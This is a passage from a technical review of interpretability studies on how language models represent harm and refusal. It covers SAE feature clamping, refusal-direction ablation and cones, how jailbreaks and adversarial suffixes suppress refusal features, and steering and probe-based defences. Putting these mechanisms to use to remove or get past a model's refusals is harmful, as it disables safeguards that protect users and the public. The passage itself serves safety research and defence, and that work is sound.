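Lee, Breck and Arditi applied it to three borderline requests that Gemma normally answers: a strategy for hugging someone, a lab experiment with a new bacterium, and getting a client to pay for a service. The top features included sexual content for the hugging request, infectious disease for the lab experiment and scams for the client request. When the researchers added one of these features at layer 5, on the prompt tokens only, Gemma refused, usually for a matching reason. It warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen" when they added the infectious disease feature. Randomly chosen features changed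 the refusal signal much less. The features with the most negative scores for the hugging request concerned greetings, farewells and friendly gestures, as one would expect if they made the request seem innocent.

A commenter on the post objected that models seem to decide to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards, so the wording of a refusal is only circumstantial evidence about its cause. That is a fair objection to the quoted replies, but it doesn't affect the gradients or the finding that adding the features caused refusals. The small scale is a bigger limitation. The team wrote just three prompts, by hand, to sit near the refusal boundary, and chose layer 5 arbitrarily. They also suspected that the method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, where the signal may be saturated. Yeo and colleagues tested exactly those requests. Together, the two studies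 show that adding harm-related features can create a refusal and suppressing them can weaken one.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a similar separation without SAEs in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025). They compared the model's state at the last token of the user's instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat tokens after the instruction. The informative cases were harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. They report opposite results at the two positions for these cases in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. An accepted harmful request resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled other accepted requests at the end of the prompt.

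The second pattern could also occur if the model had misclassified the request by that point. To separate harm from refusal more directly, the team extracted a direction at each position and tested both on a different task. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

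Harmful requests are a better test than harmless ones. For a harmless request, "No" is both the correct verdict on harm and a refusal-like word, so the result is less decisive. For a harmful request, the normal answer is "Certainly", and if the refusal direction meant "harmful", adding it should reinforce that answer. In the example that Zhao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, adding it produced "No". This suggests that the direction pushes the model towards words of refusal whether or not it represents the request as harmful.

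The team's summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This matches the split Yeo and colleagues found with a different method, and is probably the best independent support for their labels.

Later work supports the separation but complicates its measurement. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions in 12 small models, including some whose refusal direction had been removed. On average, these directions ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time. Removing the refusal direction changed this figure by at most 0.3 percentage points, so recognition of harm doesn't depend on that direction. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and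 refusal as separable directions.

However, a large angle between two such directions is poor evidence that they represent two concepts, because the choice of tokens alone can produce one. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions to harmful and harmless prompts, one by pooling over all the prompt's tokens and one from the last token alone. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the activations used to fit the other.

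The last token of an instruction is also a risky place to measure harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the identity of that token explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Llorente-Saguer points out, for example, that the harmful requests in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless ones in Alpaca usually don't, so a "harm" direction could partly be detecting punctuation. This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' question about harm less than their clusters, because a direction that only detects punctuation should not change the model's answer about whether a request is harmful.

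### One direction or several

The studies above mostly treat refusal as a single direction fed by many features. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the single direction. They used gradient descent to train vectors to meet much the same criteria by which Arditi and colleagues had selected theirs: adding the vector should induce refusal, and removing it should end refusal without changing ordinary answers. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A cone contains every combination

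r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b vectors are perpendicular to one another and no λ is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In Gemma-2-2B, results deteriorated beyond four.

Finding many vectors that can induce refusal is weak evidence that a model has many refusal mechanisms. Suppose later layers trigger a refusal when the state's component along a single direction r reaches 5, and a harmless request starts at 2. A push along r needs a length of 3, a push at 60 degrees to r needs a length of 6, and one at 75 degrees needs about 12. All three pushes cause a refusal, although the layers respond to only one direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a real example of several directions inducing refusal, in this case for lack of knowledge. Three directions in Qwen3-1.7B,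 between 50 and 81 degrees apart, each turned most wrong answers into refusal openings.

Removal is a harder test, because projecting out a vector perpendicular to r leaves the component along r unchanged in that layer but can still change it in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of them together jailbroke more prompts than removing the standard refusal direction.

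This is the strongest evidence against a single mechanism, but it has two weaknesses. The team trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which it had generated with the standard refusal direction, and it enforced independence only at the last token. Still, the result is consistent with Yeo and colleagues' first test, which suggested that Gemma's harm features can affect refusal without acting through the shared refusal features.

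Other results suggest that one direction dominates even where several exist. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing only the secondary directions in Qwen3-8B was much less effective. Adding the second direction induced some refusals but soon produced garbage, and adding the third or fourth did almost nothing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests are more concentrated in one leading component than mistaken refusals of harmless ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a finding that one dominant direction governs refusal in Llama-3-8B while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjust it. The paper concludes that removing refusal may not require several directions, even if its representation is multi-dimensional.

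Joad and colleagues try to reconcile the two positions. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete requests, and most pairs had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing Gemma-2-9B hard along any of them made it refuse at least 92% of the test prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction changed the style of the refusals. Along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's limitations, while along the main safety direction every refusal cited safety.

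Their SAE analysis suggests that different kinds of refusal share a core of features, with others specific to certain topics or styles. In each of three layers, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished each kind of refusal, and between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. The overlap is probably inflated, because ten of the 11 comparisons used the same pool of harmless prompts, and any feature with unusually low activation on that pool would tend to appear on all ten lists. They also read the features only at the token just before the reply, when the refusal may already be largely determined, so they would miss harm features that fire only on earlier words.

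In Gemma, removing the direction for any one kind of refusal stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. Removing the safety direction alone stopped only 1.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing it made safety refusals collapse. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a component, but a direction computed from one kind can miss much of it.

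"One direction" and "many features" mostly describe the same thing at two levels, since many features can raise or lower a single quantity that later layers use. Joad and colleagues take much the same view, and Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with it if harmfulness contributes to that quantity without being identical to it. The main disagreement is over whether all refusals depend on that quantity. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions in Gemma-2-2B, which makes this doubtful for that model, even though a single direction is enough to switch most of its refusals on or off.

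## What jailbreaks do to the features

Unlike the earlier experiments, which changed the model's internals, Yeo and colleagues' third experiment changed only the prompt. If jailbreaks work the same way as clamping, the refusal features should be less active on a successful jailbreak than on a plain version of the same request. The team tested jailbreaks that reworded the whole request and others that added a few words to the end.

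### Rewording the request

The reworded requests came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some disguised. About 70% of the disguised harmful prompts succeeded on each model. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the successful ones so that the harm was obvious, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the rewrite. For each group of features, they then calculated the suppression rate, here the relative fall in activation from the plain version to the disguised one. For comparison, they did the same with disguised prompts that had failed.

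| Model | Features | Fall when the jailbreak succeeded | Fall when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Refusal | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Gemma | Harm | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama | Refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama | Harm | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the refusal features' activations fall about four times as far when the jailbreak succeeds as when it fails. However, the team selected these pairs by their outcome. In every successful pair, the model refused one version and answered the other, so anything that tracks the decision has to differ, including the probability that the reply opens with "I". The comparison therefore can't show whether the fall causes the model to comply or only accompanies it. It does show that the features, which the team chose using the plain questions in CatQA, also track refusal on jailbreak prompts.

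The clamping results suggest that the fall in feature activation is too small to fully explain why the jailbreaks work. A relative fall of 0.73 equals a multiplier of 0.27. In the earlier sweep on Gemma, a multiplier of −1, which is a relative fall of 2, gave a jailbreak score of only 29. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the exact features were different, but disguising a request probably changes a lot more in Gemma than these few features.

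GPT-4o also sometimes changed more than the wording. One disguised prompt is a request for a tool that creates several TikTok accounts and collects videos for data analysis. In its rewrite, GPT-4o called the collection "unauthorized" and the tool "illicit". The refusal features differ by 0.91 on this pair, but the two requests aren't quite the same. Gemma refused only 38% of the rewrites and Llama 42%, so many of the requests apparently didn't need a disguise to avoid refusal.

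The harm features are more informative because selecting pairs by outcome doesn't force them to change. In Llama they barely fall, as if the model still detects the harm but no longer refuses. In Gemma they fall by about half. Yeo and colleagues note that disguised prompts often replace the harmful verbs, and SAE features tend to respond to particular words. But they also found that the large differences came mainly from the final chat tokens, where the model's state may already reflect whether it will refuse. When jailbreaks failed on Gemma, the harm features fell more than the refusal features did, so a weaker harm signal doesn't always weaken refusal to the same extent.

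### Adding a suffix

An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker appends to a harmful request. The best-known method, GCG, finds these strings by optimization, and they usually look like gibberish. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The state at the last token stayed very similar to the refusal direction with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced the similarity to about the level of harmless requests.

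Arditi and colleagues also looked at the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they contributed less to the refusal direction. The harmful words were still in the prompt, but the heads passed on less information from them. They describe the analysis as preliminary, since it covers one suffix on one model.

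GCG didn't work on Gemma or Llama, so Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes from a collection called AdvSuffixes, such as ones that present the request as fiction or satire. They added each suffix one token at a time and measured the suppression rate of the refusal features. With the full suffixes, the rate was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Clamping the harm features without a suffix gave rates of 0.50 and 0.49.

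In one Gemma example, suppression jumped at the word "fictional", and from then on clamping the harm features added much less. Yeo and colleagues infer that such words affect the refusal features much as clamping the harm features does. The added suppression could also shrink because clamping removes a fixed fraction of whatever activation remains. Suppose the refusal features start at 10 and clamping always halves them. Without a suffix, clamping removes 5, but if the suffix has already reduced them to 3, clamping removes only 1.5. As a fraction of the starting value, the added suppression falls from 0.5 to 0.15.

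Unlike Arditi and colleagues, the team reports no test with random suffixes, so some of the suppression could come from adding any text at all. The team also doesn't report how often the suffixes jailbreak the models. The tokens that increased suppression most were plausible in Gemma but looked noisy in Llama. The suffix result is therefore suggestive for Gemma and weak for Llama.

### Whether the harm signal survives

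Other studies disagree about whether jailbreaks keep the model from representing a request as harmful or only keep it from refusing. Zhao and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals on jailbreak prompts, at the same two token positions as before. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of jailbreak. This is closer to Yeo and colleagues' result for Llama than to their result for Gemma.

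*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Poems and distracting extra tasks lowered the signal most, but they were not the most successful attacks. Part of the disagreement may come from how the signal was measured. The study checked its harmfulness direction by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but a refusal direction would pass the same check.

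The effect also seems to depend on the attack. *HARC* compares three well-known ones. DAN, a role-play prompt, lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which presents the request as code, lowers both. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, lowers harmfulness but raises refusal. With DAN and PAIR, both signals are strong again while the model writes its reply, but *HARC* considers this too late to change the outcome.

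The PAIR result is evidence against the claim that all jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal. But such suppression is common, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that jailbreak prompts markedly reduce similarity to the refusal direction.

### Suppressing and restoring single features

Yeo and colleagues never ran the reverse test, which would be to raise the refusal features on a successful jailbreak and see whether the model refuses again. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, tried a version of it with transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector from features, while a transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream. A feature s with activation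 a therefore affects a later feature f by roughly

change in f's input ≈ a (d_s·e_f)

If this dot product is negative, s suppresses f. Suppose a harmful request gives f an input of 8, and f needs an input of at least 2 to activate. A suppressor with activation 10 and a dot product of −0.5 lowers the input to 3. A second one like it lowers the input to −2, so f does not activate, even though the request still contributes 8. A jailbreak could work this way by activating features for fiction that suppress a safety feature.

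Swain and Dutta studied five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In each model, they picked 50 features that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones, and set them to zero one at a time. Depending on the model, 78–100% of these features turned at least one refusal into compliance when zeroed. This is an easy criterion to meet, since they tested each feature on up to 100 prompts, but zeroing the most influential feature turned refusal into compliance on 82.5% of its prompts.

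They then used PAIR to turn refused requests into successful jailbreaks and tracked ten features in each of three chat models. Activation fell in 20 of the 30 features, by as much as 80%, and the suppressors' total influence rose in 19 of those 20. The other ten features became more active. One of them, in Gemma-3-4B, was the feature whose removal had ended the most refusals, so a jailbreak doesn't necessarily suppress the features that matter most for refusal. As in Yeo and colleagues' study, the refused and successful prompts were matched by outcome, so the comparison doesn't establish cause.

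For that, Swain and Dutta kept the prompt fixed and multiplied the activations of a feature's suppressors.

| Features amplified | Multiplier | Change in the target feature | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressors | 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors | 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors | 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features | 8 | −6% | 5% |

This is better evidence that suppression can cause compliance, and the control uses active features from the same layers. PAIR increased suppression at most fourfold in the chat models, so the first two rows are more realistic. The suppressors presumably influence many other features too, and those effects may explain some of the compliance.

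Swain and Dutta also ran the reverse test on jailbreaks that had worked, setting one feature back to its activation on the original, refused prompt. Refusal returned in 27 of 182 cases (about 15%), and the rate for individual features ranged from 0 to 30%. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together, so losing one can end refusal even though restoring one rarely brings it back.

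That conclusion is plausible, but the test is poor evidence for it. It used the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had no chat training and continues text instead of following instructions. Its "refusals" repeat the prompt or change the subject. In one example, the model responds to a request for discriminatory interview questions with a math exercise about phone subscriptions, and it produces the same exercise when the researchers remove a safety feature. A stronger test of Yeo and colleagues' claim would restore all the refusal features together in a chat model.

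### Steering as a defence

A defender can also push features towards refusal on every prompt and check whether jailbreaks still work. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2024 by amplifying features that are active when a model refuses. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this increased refusals but substantially lowered scores on tests such as MMLU as the amplification became stronger.

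Assogba and colleagues instead chose features by comparing their activations on the words of harmful requests presented alone and inside five jailbreak templates. They kept the features that shifted most consistently, and added the average shift back at one middle layer while the model ran. Because the decoder is linear, this is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream.

The team tested this defence on four models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The next table gives results for those two on 12 kinds of jailbreak, seven of which the team had not used to choose features. Safety is 100 minus a score for how harmful the replies are. The mild setting is the one with the highest safety that lowers no other measure by more than 10 points. The strong setting has no such limit.

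| Model | Steering | Safety | Instruction following | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 53.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma | Mild | 63.3 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemma | Strong | 99.6 | 25.5 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama | None | 67.5 | 84.5 | 68.2 | 99.8 |
| Llama | Mild | 74.1 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama | Strong | 99.3 | 29.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |

The near-perfect safety scores are misleading. The team measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, so at the strong setting Llama is safe mainly because it writes nonsense. Mild steering helps modestly but makes both models noticeably worse at following instructions. For Llama, adding a prompt reminder to behave responsibly worked better, raising the safety score to 77.3 with almost no side effects.

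Steering was more useful against PAIR. With losses of up to 25 points allowed on each measure, it raised safety from 22.0 to 67.5 in Gemma and from 17.3 to 66.7 in Llama. Steering with the average difference in the residual stream, without an SAE, reached only 48.4 in Gemma and 18.3 in Llama. Choosing features with an SAE produced a better vector, but the losses were still considerable.

All of the top 25 features for Llama were less active inside the jailbreak templates. The selection method could also have selected features that became more active, so this is some independent evidence that jailbreaks mostly suppress features. But their labels describe subjects such as music artists, healthy drinks and Java classes. Eight of the first nine also have nearly the same average activation on the plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.2. These eight may reflect a shared cause, such as the request's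 position at the start of the prompt, more than eight separate concepts related to harm.

### What the probes predict

In their last experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on plain harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The dense probe used the whole residual stream at the best layer, and the sparse probe used only the refusal features. They then tested both probes on new plain harmful prompts and on disguised harmful prompts that had jailbroken the model. The table gives the accuracy of each probe, including a "random" probe that the paper doesn't explain but that presumably used randomly chosen features.

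| Model | Probe | Average | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Dense | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma | Sparse | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama | Dense | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama | Sparse | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Llama | Random | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The sparse probe scores much better, but the random probes' results suggest that the plain and disguised prompts have opposite labels. Gemma's random probe is wrong on every plain prompt and right on every disguised one. With opposite labels, a probe that had learned nothing would score this way if it gave the same answer every time. Llama's random probe shows the reverse pattern. The plain prompts are labelled harmful, so the disguised ones must be labelled harmless, even though they are harmful requests that the model went on to fulfil. The paper's text confirms this,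 since it expects a good probe to detect "the adversarial harmful as harmless".

The sparse probe is therefore good at predicting whether the model will refuse, but not whether a request is harmful. This is expected, because the team chose its features for their effect on refusal. It is worse than the dense probe at detecting harm in the disguised prompts, labeling 34% of them harmful in Llama and 15% in Gemma, compared with 97% and 48% for the dense probe. These figures don't show that the dense probe is a good detector, because the test contained no harmless prompts, and a probe that labeled everything harmful would score 100%.

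A prediction of refusal could still help researchers study the model, but it would make a poor safety filter because it tends to miss harmful prompts when a jailbreak has worked. A filter needs a signal that persists despite the jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues built a filter called Latent Guard from the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3.
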